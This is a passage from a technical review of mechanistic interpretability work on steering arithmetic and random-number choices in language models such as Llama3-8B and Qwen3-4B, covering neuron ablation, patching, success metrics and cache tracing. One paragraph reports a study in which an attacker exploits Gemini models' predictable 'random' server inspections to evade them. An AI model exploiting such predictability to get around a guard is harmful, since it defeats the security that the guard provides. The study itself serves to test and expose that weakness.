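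These accounts are mostly compatible. The helix describes how the model stores numbers in the residual stream, while the heuristics describe when individual neurons are active and which answers they promote. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 could be reading the position of the helix's clocks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled individual neurons in GPT-J as functions of the helix. The search by Arora and colleagues also fits this picture well. They found neurons for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to the helix's three short periods, whereas division by 3, 7 or 9 corresponds to none of them.

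One disagreement is whether to call the process an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the models carry out a definite procedure, but Nikankin and colleagues think that they combine many memorised rules. This affects how far we should expect an intervention to generalise. A single procedure should respond to the same rotation for every pair of numbers, while a collection of partly reliable rules may respond well on one sum and not at all on another. Neurons for multiples of 13 in multiplication are hard to explain with clocks of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the collection of rules currently looks more plausible for operations other than addition.

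The findings also differ on which layers compute the answer. In GPT-2-XL, the attention layers determine the remainder, and removing the short-period components from the MLP layers does no harm. In Llama3-8B, the attention heads mostly copy the operands, and MLP neurons determine the last digit. Each finding may be true of its own model, so an engineer would have to check which model hers resembles before choosing what to change.

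### Why a needed neuron may be useless to boost

The knock-outs show that the labelled neurons are needed, but it doesn't follow that turning them up would make the model better at arithmetic.

Suppose that for 226 − 68 the model's leading candidates are 158 with a logit of 5.0, 258 with 4.8 and 157 with 4.0, and that a neuron for results from 150 to 180 adds 0.5 to the logit of each number in that range. Switching the neuron off lowers 158 to 4.5 and the model answers 258, so the model needs the neuron to get this subtraction right. Suppose that on another subtraction with the answer 158, the model wrongly answers 157, giving it a logit of 4.2 and 158 only 4.0. Doubling the neuron's activation adds 0.5 to both, and the model still answers 157, because the neuron helps separate 158 from distant numbers but not from neighbouring ones.

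Both knock-out tests used only prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly, where the neurons' combined effect was already enough. The tests therefore don't show which neurons contribute too little when the model is wrong, which further weakens the inference that boosting them would correct errors. Nikankin and colleagues themselves doubt that steering is the way to improve a model's arithmetic. A neuron's natural activation may also be close to the most useful one, and raising it can give later layers inputs unlike those in training, so the effect of a boost has to be tested directly.

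## Experiments that replace a correct sum with a chosen answer

The most direct way to test a boost is to pick a wrong answer in advance and try to make the model give it. This is harder than lowering accuracy, because the model has to give one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. For 120 + 16, Llama3-8B could give about a thousand wrong numbers. If an experimenter predicts 137 and the model answers 137 nearly every time, random damage is a poor explanation.

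Models' errors aren't completely random, though. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama3-8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors had only one wrong digit. A damaged model may also favour some wrong answers over others, so the fair comparison is how often it gives the chosen answer when damaged but not steered.

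Studies also differ in what they count as a success. Suppose the model's original answer is 136 and the experimenter wants 137:

| New answer | Any larger number counts | Any number ending in 7 counts | Only the last digit may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | success | success | success |
| 147 | success | success | failure |
| 127 | failure | success | failure |
| 950 | success | failure | failure |

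A success rate of 70% is therefore impressive under the strictest rule, but much less so if any larger number will do.

### Turning 136 into 137

Du and colleagues worked mainly on addition in Llama3-8B, using 10,000 sums with operands and results between 0 and 999. They patched each neuron in layers 16 to 31 separately, scored its effect as Nikankin and colleagues did, and kept the 320 with the largest average effect. Setting all 320 to zero cut the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. The random neurons are an easy comparison to beat, since most neurons contribute little to any sum. The experiment shows that the 320 neurons matter a great deal for addition, but it doesn't show which of them promote a last digit of 6.

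To find out, Du and colleagues first tried Nikankin and colleagues' labelling test, but only 66 of the 320 neurons passed it for any rule. They concluded that a neuron's strongest activations don't fully show what it does. So few neurons may have passed partly because Du and colleagues used a shorter list of rules, which covered only the digits of the result and left out ranges, remainders and everything about the operands.

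Du and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the last digit of the result from the 320 activations on a given sum, and separate classifiers for the tens and hundreds digits. Each classifier multiplies the activations by two matrices with no nonlinearity between them, which is equivalent to using a single table with a weight for every neuron and digit. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers ranked the neurons for "ends in 6" by the absolute size of their weights for 6, so a neuron that becomes inactive on sums ending in 6 can rank as high as one that becomes active.

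A large weight shows only that a neuron's activation helps identify the digit. The steering experiment tests whether the neuron also influences the answer.

For 120 + 16, the experimenters zero the activations of the top 50 neurons for results ending in 6. These include neuron 10,778 in layer 30, which ranks second for that digit. They then set each of the top 50 neurons for results ending in 7, including neuron 10,436 in layer 28, to its average activation over all sums that end in 7. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the model answers 137 instead of 136.

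The second step can raise or lower a neuron's activation. Activations in Llama models can be negative, and a neuron whose value vector lowers the logits of numbers ending in 7 raises those logits when its activation is negative. Setting each neuron to its own average moves its activation in the right direction, so the direction doesn't have to be worked out separately.

The experimenter can read the digit to replace from the model's normal answer. Choosing the new digit is easy when any wrong answer will do, but harder when correcting errors, as Du and colleagues did with 213 wrong answers.

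### Which digits move

Averaged over the 90 ways to change one digit into another, the method succeeded on 81.4% of sums in the ones place and 68.1% in the tens place, with 50 neurons per digit. In the hundreds place it succeeded on only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons per digit.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. In the ones place, changing 6 to 7 worked 98.5% of the time and changing 0 to 2 worked 95.2%, but changing 9 to 4 worked only 21.9%. Du and colleagues found that the method often does badly when the two digits are far apart, and they suggest this may be related to the helix on which models seem to store numbers. Their published rates support the idea. If we treat the digits as points on a ten-hour clock, the average is 96% for neighbouring digits and 62% for opposite ones. The neighbours include 9 and 0, the two digits farthest apart on an ordinary number line, and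 changing 9 to 0 worked 99.4% of the time.

Distance doesn't fully explain the results, since 8 and 3 are also opposite each other and changing 8 to 3 worked 84.1% of the time. The success with neighbours may also have a less interesting explanation. If 137 is already the model's second choice for 120 + 16, removing the support for 136 may be enough to produce it, and the neurons for 7 may add little. Du and colleagues report how much accuracy falls when they only set neurons to zero, but not how often this alone produces the target digit.

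Success rates in the tens place show a pattern that Du and colleagues don't discuss. They averaged 77% when the old and new tens digits were both even or both odd, and 61% otherwise. A wave with period 20 might explain this. Changing the tens digit by an even number moves the answer by a multiple of 20, which leaves such a wave unchanged, while changing it by an odd number turns the wave upside down. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reliably read a wave with that period from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Du and colleagues used. Their finding fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

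In the hundreds place, the method almost never worked on results below 200. For example, it never turned a result in the 100s, such as 136, into one in the 400s. Without the results below 200, the average rises to about 48%. Perhaps many neurons outside the top hundred also respond to the rough size of the answer and still promote small numbers.

Du and colleagues list ten failures, five from a pair of digits that usually works (0 to 2) and five from a pair that usually doesn't (0 to 4). In six, the model still gave the correct sum, for example 560 + 350 = 910, and in the other four it gave no number. Ten cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the method sometimes fails because the intervention is too weak and sometimes because it disrupts the model too much.

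The rates are also hard to interpret, because Du and colleagues define success as an answer that fits the pattern for the new digit and don't say whether the other digits must stay the same. If 147 counts as a success, 81.4% overstates how often the model gives the exact number. The other digits might change because the average over all sums ending in 7 mixes small and large results, so setting a neuron to that average removes any information about size that it normally carries.

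### Other models and subtraction

The same procedure worked less well in the two other models that Du and colleagues tried. In Llama3.2-3B, with the same settings, the average in the ones place was 49.4%. In Llama3-70B it was 42.3%, after they had located 640 arithmetic neurons instead of 320. (They report changing 50 neurons per digit in this model in the text, but 640 in the caption to the results.) A larger model is evidently not easier to steer this way. All these averages are still well above the roughly 10% expected if the last digit were random.

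For subtraction in Llama3-8B, Du and colleagues again located 640 neurons and changed 150 per digit. The average success rate was 61.4%, ranging from 8.6% for changing 5 to 0 to 97.3% for changing 8 to 7. The classifier didn't reach 90% accuracy, even with twice as many neurons. Du and colleagues suspect that subtraction depends on rules missing from their list.

### Clean channels

Du and colleagues explain why the top neurons are so effective by comparing neurons to radio channels. On a clean channel, the neuron's activations for sums ending in 7 barely overlap with its activations for other sums. On a noisy one they overlap a lot. To measure this they use a signal-to-noise ratio,

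SNR = (μ_7 − μ_other) / √(σ_7² + σ_other²),

where μ_7 and σ_7 are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on sums ending in 7, and μ_other and σ_other are the same for the other nine digits combined. For example, a neuron that averages 3 on sums ending in 7 and 1 on all others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, has a ratio of 2/√2, or about 1.4.

The average ratio is lower for lower-ranked neurons, so the top neurons have cleaner channels. This is not very surprising, because the ranking comes from a classifier that Du and colleagues trained to tell the digits apart. They therefore also tried choosing neurons by the ratio itself, which worked much better than choosing at random but clearly worse than using the classifier.

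The gap has at least two possible causes. The classifier uses all the neurons together, and a neuron that is noisy by itself can be informative in combination with others. The ratio also does not include the value vector, so it can favour neurons that have little effect on the answer.

### Changing the operands too

If a model has computed 136 from 120 and 16, neurons that respond to the last digits of the operands may still support 136 after the experimenter has changed the neurons for the result. Du and colleagues tried changing both. They shifted the last digit that the neurons indicate for each operand, so that the two shifts together matched the change in the result. They tested this on five pairs of digits on which the original method had done badly:

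| Change in the last digit | Result neurons only | Result and operand neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| 0 to 5 | 37.4% | 40.7% |
| 0 to 6 | 47.5% | 49.9% |
| 8 to 4 | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| 9 to 4 | 21.9% | 35.3% |

The average gain is 6.4 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 3.5, which doesn't match the values in its chart.) Most of the gain comes from the last two pairs, and even there the method fails on more than half of the sums. So inconsistent information about the operands is probably only a small part of the problem.

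### Swapping digits between two sums

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used a stricter definition of success and changed many more neurons. They ran a model on pairs of problems, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, and copied the activations of one group of neurons from the second run into the first. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573. Both 773 and 578 would count as failures.

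To find the groups, they sorted sums by the two digits in a given place. For the units, 347 + 231 belongs with all the other sums in which the first number ends in 7 and the second in 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which compares how much its activation varies between these classes with how much it varies within them:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c².

Here n_c is the number of sums in class c, μ_c and σ_c² are the average and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and μ is its overall average. A neuron scores high for the units place if its activation depends mostly on the two units digits. Baeumel and colleagues put every neuron that scores above a threshold into the group for that place. In Llama3-8B, these groups cover 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the layers concerned. By contrast, Du and colleagues changed at most 100 neurons in the whole model to replace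 a last digit.

For each swap, Baeumel and colleagues tracked the probabilities of all eight answers that can be built by taking each digit from one result or the other. When they swapped the hundreds group in Llama3-8B, the average probability of the intended answer rose from 0.23% to 45.79%, and that of the original answer fell by 77 points. The other six answers gained less than 7 points in total, so the swap was quite specific among the eight, but about 25 points went to answers outside them.

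The units group was less specific. Swapping it raised the intended answer by 31 points, but it also added 11 points to the answer that took both its units and tens digits from the second problem.

This table shows how often the swap changed the model's top answer to exactly the intended one, for pairs of problems with the same first number:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
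| Llama3-8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |
| Llama3-70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama3-70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |

These rates are somewhat inflated, because Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds and report the best one for each digit. Still, the rates are good evidence that separate groups of neurons influence separate digits.

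Baeumel and colleagues found the hundreds digit the easiest to change in Llama3-8B, but Du and colleagues found it the hardest. The choice of sums may explain much of this difference. Nearly all of Du and colleagues' complete failures were on sums below 200, and Baeumel and colleagues had no sums that small because they added only three-digit numbers.

They also avoided sums with carries, except in one experiment on carries, where they copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The units digits 7 and 5 make 12, so a model that had recalculated the sum would add the carry to the tens and answer 582. The answer that gained most was 572. The units neurons evidently determine the digit 2 without passing on the carry, which the model must compute elsewhere. Copying them therefore changes a digit in the output without making the model add different numbers.

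Addition and subtraction mostly depend on different neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the two operations shared 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. An engineer who had found the neurons for a last digit of 7 in addition would probably have to search again for subtraction.

### Pushing towards larger numbers

Earlier work used a much looser definition of success. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, to predict the logarithm of the model's answer. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving along it should increase the encoded number. They steered Mistral-7B without using a circuit, by adding a fixed amount of this direction at six consecutive layers while the model summed four-digit numbers.

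Zhu and colleagues counted any output larger than the original as a success. By this standard, the method worked on 73% of sums when they pushed at layers 14 to 19. In their example, 2936 + 3519, the model's answer rose from 6455 to 12515, a number they had not chosen in advance. The result shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, which is all they needed to show.

They also tried to make the model give an exact number they had chosen, by moving along the direction until the probe predicted that number. The model still gave its original answer. They suggest that adding a vector may push the residual stream away from values the model can use, and that rotating it might work better.

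Levy and Geva trained a probe on layer 3 of Llama3-8B that places each digit on a circle, then moved a digit to the opposite point, which changes it by 5. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. They tested this on prompts such as "375 + 0 =", where the model only has to repeat a number. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half the cases it came close, typically missing the intended digit by one. When they adapted the linear method of Zhu and colleagues to aim at a specific number, it succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for picking a number at random.

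The same kind of linear push can look quite successful or nearly useless, depending on what counts as success. Most of the drop from 73% to under 1% is probably due to the different standards, but the models and layers also differ, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the standard.

A probe may also be able to read information from a direction that fails to steer the model at all. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested this with carries. In two versions of a model, probes could tell whether a column passed a carry to the next about 72% and 75% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. The experimenters then selected 73 problems in which switching one carry would change exactly one digit of the result, and pushed along the carry direction. The push didn't make the model favour the answer with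 that digit changed any more than matched control pushes did.

### Neurons with several functions

Du and colleagues attribute their imperfect control to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so many neurons take part in several features. Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of every number ending in 7 and another 0.5 to every number from 150 to 180. An experimenter who turns it on to get 137 raises 137's logit by 0.5 but 157's by 1.0. Zeroing a neuron can cause the reverse problem. If the neuron promotes both "ends in 6" and "130 to 140", zeroing it also removes some of the support for 137.

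Some evidence supports this. When Du and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one last digit, accuracy also fell a little on sums with other last digits. In Baeumel and colleagues' experiment, the units group affected the tens digit, and some probability went to answers outside their eight combinations.

Superposition is a less natural explanation for the failures in which the model still gives the correct sum. There, the rest of the network probably still supported that sum strongly enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for addition contained about 3,200 neurons, ten times the 320 that Du and colleagues chose from. Zeroing those 320 ruins the model's accuracy, but the remaining neurons may still contribute. Feucht and colleagues had a similar problem when they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards chosen sums by changing its waves. They had to make the waves ten times their natural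 size, and they think this may mean that the waves alone can't fully override what later layers compute.

The push required also varies from sum to sum. In an experiment from *The Shape of Addition* (2026), pushing along a carry direction changed an output digit between 4 and 5. One sum whose 5 was far from the boundary needed a push of about −0.5 to become a 4, while another whose 5 was close to the boundary needed only −0.1. A fixed push of −0.1 would therefore change the second sum but not the first.

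These two kinds of failure need opposite fixes. If the model still gives the original answer, the experimenter can change more neurons or change them more strongly. If the other digits change or the model stops giving numbers, she should change fewer neurons or change them less strongly. A single success rate doesn't distinguish the two failures, so it helps to record separately how often the target digit appears, how often the other digits stay the same, and how often the model gives the original answer.

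## Experiments in which every answer is valid

If a model correctly answers an addition problem with 136, steering it to 137 makes the answer wrong, so the intervention has to overcome everything in the network that supports the correct sum. If the prompt instead asks for any number from 1 to 30, steering the model from 17 to 15 keeps the answer valid. The model may still strongly favour 17, but not because 17 is correct. A reply of 52, or no number at all, would still show that the intervention had damaged something. Huang and Liu (2026) used this design in *When Every Choice Is Correct* to study what determines a model's choice among equally good answers. The same question arises when a model has to pick one of several equivalent tools or programming languages.

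### What models choose

A model with no reason to favour any number could give each of the thirty numbers a probability of 1/30, but chat models' probabilities are far from equal. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities exactly instead of sampling replies. Many models write 17 as two tokens, "1" and "7", so Ansari multiplied the probabilities of a number's tokens by the probability that the model stops after them. Without that last factor, the probability for 1 would include every reply that begins with a 1.

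Ansari compared 15 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had further training to follow instructions. In all 15 pairs, the instruction-tuned version's answers were further from uniform. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, the tuned Gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability that rounds to 1.000, and the tuned Qwen3-4B gave it 0.98. Tuning can also shift the preference away from 17. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B slightly favoured 17, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. The tuned models are more alike in which numbers they avoid. They almost never choose either end of the range, and between 1 and 100 they rarely choose a multiple of ten, although base models choose those about as often as chance would predict.

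An attacker could exploit these habits. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who had learned the models' habits could hit the least inspected server and succeed at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random guard.

The number a model is most likely to choose also depends on the prompt. Ansari found that Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of about 0.96. Huang and Liu, who used other wordings and a different scoring rule, found 0.47 for 17 and 0.53 for 15. In Qwen3-4B, adding an empty "thinking" block before the reply raised the average probability of 17 across six questions from 0.28 to 0.85.

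### Finding a neuron that changes the choice

Qwen3-4B usually answers 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30, but it often gives another number, such as 23, when the upper limit is 40. To look for neurons that cause this difference, Huang and Liu took twelve wordings of the 1-to-30 request, changed the upper limit to 20, 35, 40 or 50, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed at the last position before the answer.

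They then estimated how much each change matters in two ways. One score multiplies the change by the neuron's direct effect on the competing first digits. The other multiplies it by a gradient that estimates the effect on the whole number, including effects through later layers. They pooled the top twenty neurons on each score from the last quarter of the layers and kept the best twenty of the pool.

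Finally, they patched and zeroed these neurons one at a time. They discarded any neuron whose removal changed the model's usual answers for 1 to 10, 1 to 30 or 1 to 100. From the rest, they picked neuron 8,172 in layer 29, whose removal most increased the probability of 17 for 1 to 40. It ranked first on the gradient score but 31st on direct push, so a search based only on direct push would have missed it. Earlier exploratory tests had already pointed to this neuron, so the screen was not a blind search.

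An older version of the procedure selected the neuron with the same number in the closely related model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In Qwen3-8B, it selected neuron 385 in layer 29. No single neuron met the criterion in Qwen3-14B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

### Zeroing the neuron

Huang and Liu wrote twenty new wordings of the 1-to-40 request and sampled 32 replies to each one that met their format rules. The table shows how often the reply was 17:

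| Model | Wordings used | Intact model | Neuron set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 15% | 95% |

As a control, they zeroed a hundred random neurons, matched to the chosen one by the length of the value vector, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. They did not match the neurons by activation, and zeroing a barely active neuron removes almost nothing. The control still shows that removing just any neuron does not have this effect.

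The neuron seems to act on a much broader set of numbers than just 17. In Huang and Liu's fits, the more negative its activation becomes, the more the model favours numbers that begin with 2 or 3 over those that begin with 1. Zeroing the neuron removes this influence, so the model starts with 1, and the rest of the network supplies the 7.

For two wordings on which the answer changed from 23 to 17, the neuron's own output accounted for less than 7% of the shift from "2" to "1", and changes in the last four MLP layers accounted for about 87%. These figures were calculated from recorded activations, not from a test that held those layers fixed, but they suggest that most of the effect comes from how later layers react.

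The effect also depends on the range. On the twelve original wordings, zeroing the neuron always made 17 more likely relative to 15 when the range was 1 to 40, and always made it less likely when the range was 1 to 30. In the 2507 model, zeroing the neuron raised the probability of 17 by 0.28 for 1 to 35, by 0.03 for 1 to 38 and not at all for 1 to 45. The new wordings therefore show that the effect persists when the prompt is reworded for 1 to 40, the range Huang and Liu had used to select the neuron.

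Zeroing also had side effects. It changed Qwen3-4B's answer for 1 to 20 from 13 to 5, which Huang and Liu had wanted to avoid. On 571 arithmetic problems, it changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.01 on average, but by 0.62 on one problem. None of the three models met all the criteria Huang and Liu had set in advance.

### Why 15 can win when 17 gains on 23

Huang and Liu also tried smaller interventions, using eighteen wordings of the 1-to-30 request and two neurons in Qwen3-4B: number 8,172 in layer 29 and another in layer 34. They raised and lowered each neuron's activation by a fixed amount, a quarter of its typical change when the upper limit went from 30 to 35. Before the test, they recorded their predictions that raising the layer-29 neuron would favour 17 over 23, that raising the layer-34 neuron would do the opposite, and that lowering either would reverse its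 effect.

They measured the margin between 17 and 23, which for whole numbers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The margin moved in the predicted direction in 70 of the 72 tests. In the other two it moved by less than 0.05, which they counted as unresolved. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the wordings differ only by a full stop and twelve of the eighteen had been used to help choose the neurons. On the other six wordings, 22 of 24 predictions held.

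A randomly chosen neuron in layer 29, with its dose scaled to write a vector as long as the selected neuron's, also moved the margin in the predicted direction in 20 of 36 tests. The size of the effect is better evidence than its direction that the selected neuron is special, because the selected neuron moved the margin by about 0.6 on average and the random one by about 0.06.

A larger margin over 23 doesn't make 17 the winner, though. On the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30].", Huang and Liu raised the layer-29 neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04:

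| Number | Probability before | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 | −17% |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 | +26% |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 | −45% |

Since 23 lost proportionally more than 17 did, the margin between them grew from 15.03 to 15.43, as predicted. But 23 already had almost no chance of winning, and the real competitor, 15, overtook 17.

A uniform boost to all numbers that begin with 1 could not have done this, because it would leave the ratio of 17's probability to 15's unchanged. Huang and Liu calculated that, over the eighteen wordings, a prediction based on the exact change in each first digit's total probability could remove at most 40.9% of the error left by assuming that the edit does nothing. They measured error by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Using each number's typical change on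 the other seventeen wordings removed 89.0%. The neuron therefore has a fairly consistent effect on individual numbers as well as on first digits. However, on the prompt where 15 won, this better prediction put 17 ahead by 0.11.

The probabilities changed gradually with the dose, but the greedy answer switched abruptly between 87.5% and 100% of the full dose. With sampling, the full dose would have raised the share of 15s only from about 40% to 51%. A stronger push is not always better. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a theoretical account in which a token's probability can rise and then fall as the push grows. The useful doses lie in a middle range, where the model favours the target tokens but its output has not yet collapsed onto a few of them.

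### How the edit affects a later digit

Huang and Liu applied the edit only at the last position before the answer and switched it off before the model processed the answer's first digit. Both runs began the answer with "1". The text up to that point was identical, but one run continued with "7" and the other with "5".

The difference was in the model's cache, which stores every attention head's keys and values (the vectors that later positions receive) so that the program running the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The edit in layer 29 changed the residual stream, which changed the keys and values that layers 30 to 35 computed from it at that position. When the model processed the "1", its attention heads read these altered keys and values.

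To see which cache entries mattered, Huang and Liu swapped parts of the cache between the two runs. After the "1", the margin of 7 over 5 was +0.390 in the unedited run and −0.030 in the edited one. Because the runs differed only in the affected entries, swapping all of them necessarily exchanged the two outcomes exactly. Swapping only those in layers 32 and 33 moved the margin by about 68% of the difference between the runs.

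Putting the unedited entries from these two layers into the edited run raised its margin to +0.257 and restored the answer 17. The opposite swap lowered the unedited run's margin to +0.104, so that run still answered 17. The two swaps shifted the margin by similar amounts, but the edited run started much closer to zero. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that these layers could undo the edit but not transmit it.

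Most of the effect in layers 32 and 33 came from the values, so Huang and Liu looked for the heads that read them and found that head 26 in layer 33 stood out. When they gave this head the output it would have had with the values in those two layers unedited, the edited run's margin rose to +0.123, which restored the answer 17. This increase was about 82% of the effect of replacing all the heads in that layer, but only 36% of the effect of the original edit. Replacing the other 31 heads together also restored 17, but with a margin of only 0.004, so head 26 is distinguished by the size of its effect rather than by the change of answer.

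The direct push towards 7 was almost the same for head 26 (0.022) as for the other 31 heads combined (0.023), but the final effect on the margin was 0.153 for head 26 and 0.034 for the others. To find out why, Huang and Liu fixed the outputs of the last two MLP layers at the values they had before either replacement. The final effects were then 0.033 and 0.031, so these layers had made the effect of head 26 more than four times larger while hardly changing the combined effect of the others. Ranking heads by direct push would have missed this difference.

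### How far the result generalises

Huang and Liu traced this path on a prompt they had picked because its answer switched. Of the 199 conditions measured in the dose tests, including controls, this was the only one in which the most likely answer changed. Before the edit, the margin between 17 and 15 on this prompt was 0.39, which makes 17 about 1.5 times as probable as 15. The median margin over the eighteen wordings was about 19.8, which makes 17 nearly 400 million times as probable. A push of 0.4 can therefore change the answer on this prompt, but it makes no visible difference at the median margin.

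They then raised the dose by 5% and tried a new prompt, "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." Head 26 pushed in the same direction as before, lowering the margin of 7 over 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, but the model still answered 17.

Huang and Liu next wrote twelve new wordings of the prompt. They planned to repeat the test of the last two MLP layers on every wording that the unedited model answered with 17, but only one qualified. The model gave another valid number on eight of the others (15 on five of them) and had not chosen a number after 80 tokens on the remaining three. On the one that qualified, the MLP layers again accounted for most of the gap between head 26 and the other heads, and the answer stayed 17. The other eleven don't count as failures of the mechanism, because Huang and Liu never intervened on them. The screen was also stricter than necessary, since the five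 prompts answered with 15 could have tested the same competition between 7 and 5.

A neuron that can change a model's choice may still explain little of the normal variation in that choice. To test this, Huang and Liu swapped the neuron's activations between requests for equal probabilities and ordinary requests. On average, this moved the answer distribution less than 2% of the way towards that of the other request, although some individual swaps had large effects. In a similar test on requests for a random number, replacing the whole residual stream at layer 29 moved the distribution 42% of the way in Qwen3-4B and 35% in Qwen3-8B. Most of what distinguishes the requests must therefore lie outside this neuron.

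### Making the choices more even

Changing a model's favourite number from 17 to 15 doesn't help someone who needs all the numbers to come up equally often. In Huang and Liu's tests on Qwen3-4B, zeroing the neuron barely reduced the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution (2.31 to 2.30). They calculated that even ideal control over the first digit would leave it at 1.41, because numbers that share a first digit would still be chosen as unevenly as before.

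Other researchers have steered the entropy of a model's output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Baroni, Ayonrinde and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, gave models a choice between two options with no correct answer and asked them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models could shift their entropy as requested. The researchers also found a direction in activation space that changed the entropy without any such instruction. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that steering a model towards its internal representation of surprising text also raised the entropy of its output.

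Single neurons can also change how widely a model spreads probability across answers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes such neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and three other model families. Like the neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found, they work through the final normalisation and barely affect which answer is most likely.

An intervention that only flattens the distribution leaves the model's favourite number the most likely. Raising the temperature, which shrinks all differences between logits by the same factor, has the same limitation. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that models' number preferences persisted at very high temperatures. Gu and colleagues found that even a temperature of 10 did not make the choices uniform, and many replies at that temperature no longer followed the required format. To make thirty answers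 equally likely, an intervention would have to adjust each one by a different amount, with the largest increases for the numbers the model almost never gives.

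## Steering circuits for facts, grammar and classification

A target set can also consist of words. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer plural verbs such as "have", and after a question about a state's capital it should prefer capitals to other places. An experimenter can look for the components that promote such a set and turn them up or down, as with numbers ending in 7. Labelling these components is harder than labelling those for arithmetic, because somebody has to read examples to decide whether a neuron responds to Texas or to cities in general, while a program can check whether a neuron responds to sums ending in 7.

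### Choosing neurons for verb agreement

Grammar is a convenient place to start because changing one letter of the prompt can change the right answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested verb agreement with four kinds of unfinished sentence, such as "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers like". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, such as "The parent" for "The parents", and the score is the margin between the right verb form and the wrong one.

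Arora and colleagues, whose search for remainder neurons came up earlier, used this benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of sentence they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 others to test the choice. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so patching them one at a time would be slow. They estimated each neuron's effect instead:

score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × (change in the margin per unit of activation).

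Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and each extra unit raises the margin of "are" over "is" by 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The 0.4 is a gradient, which a computer can calculate for every neuron at once by working backwards from the network's output.

A gradient describes only very small changes, and this neuron's activation changes by 1.5. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two activations, and Arora and colleagues used ten. Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one backward calculation. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, fixed at their values on the current prompt. The scores are approximate because the divisor actually varies, as the work on GPT-2 without normalisation showed, but they are used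 only to choose neurons, and the tests ran on the unmodified model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. This count excludes attention heads and counts a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence. In the reverse test, mean-ablating only the chosen neurons removed nearly all of the margin. Because both tests use ablation, they show that a small group of neurons carries the preference for the right verb, but not how far an experimenter would have to push these neurons to turn "has" into "have".

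### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues did change activations by chosen amounts, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer "Austin" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In the chat version of the same Llama model, they traced the Dallas question to 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters:

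| Cluster | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital"; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "capital" in all four |
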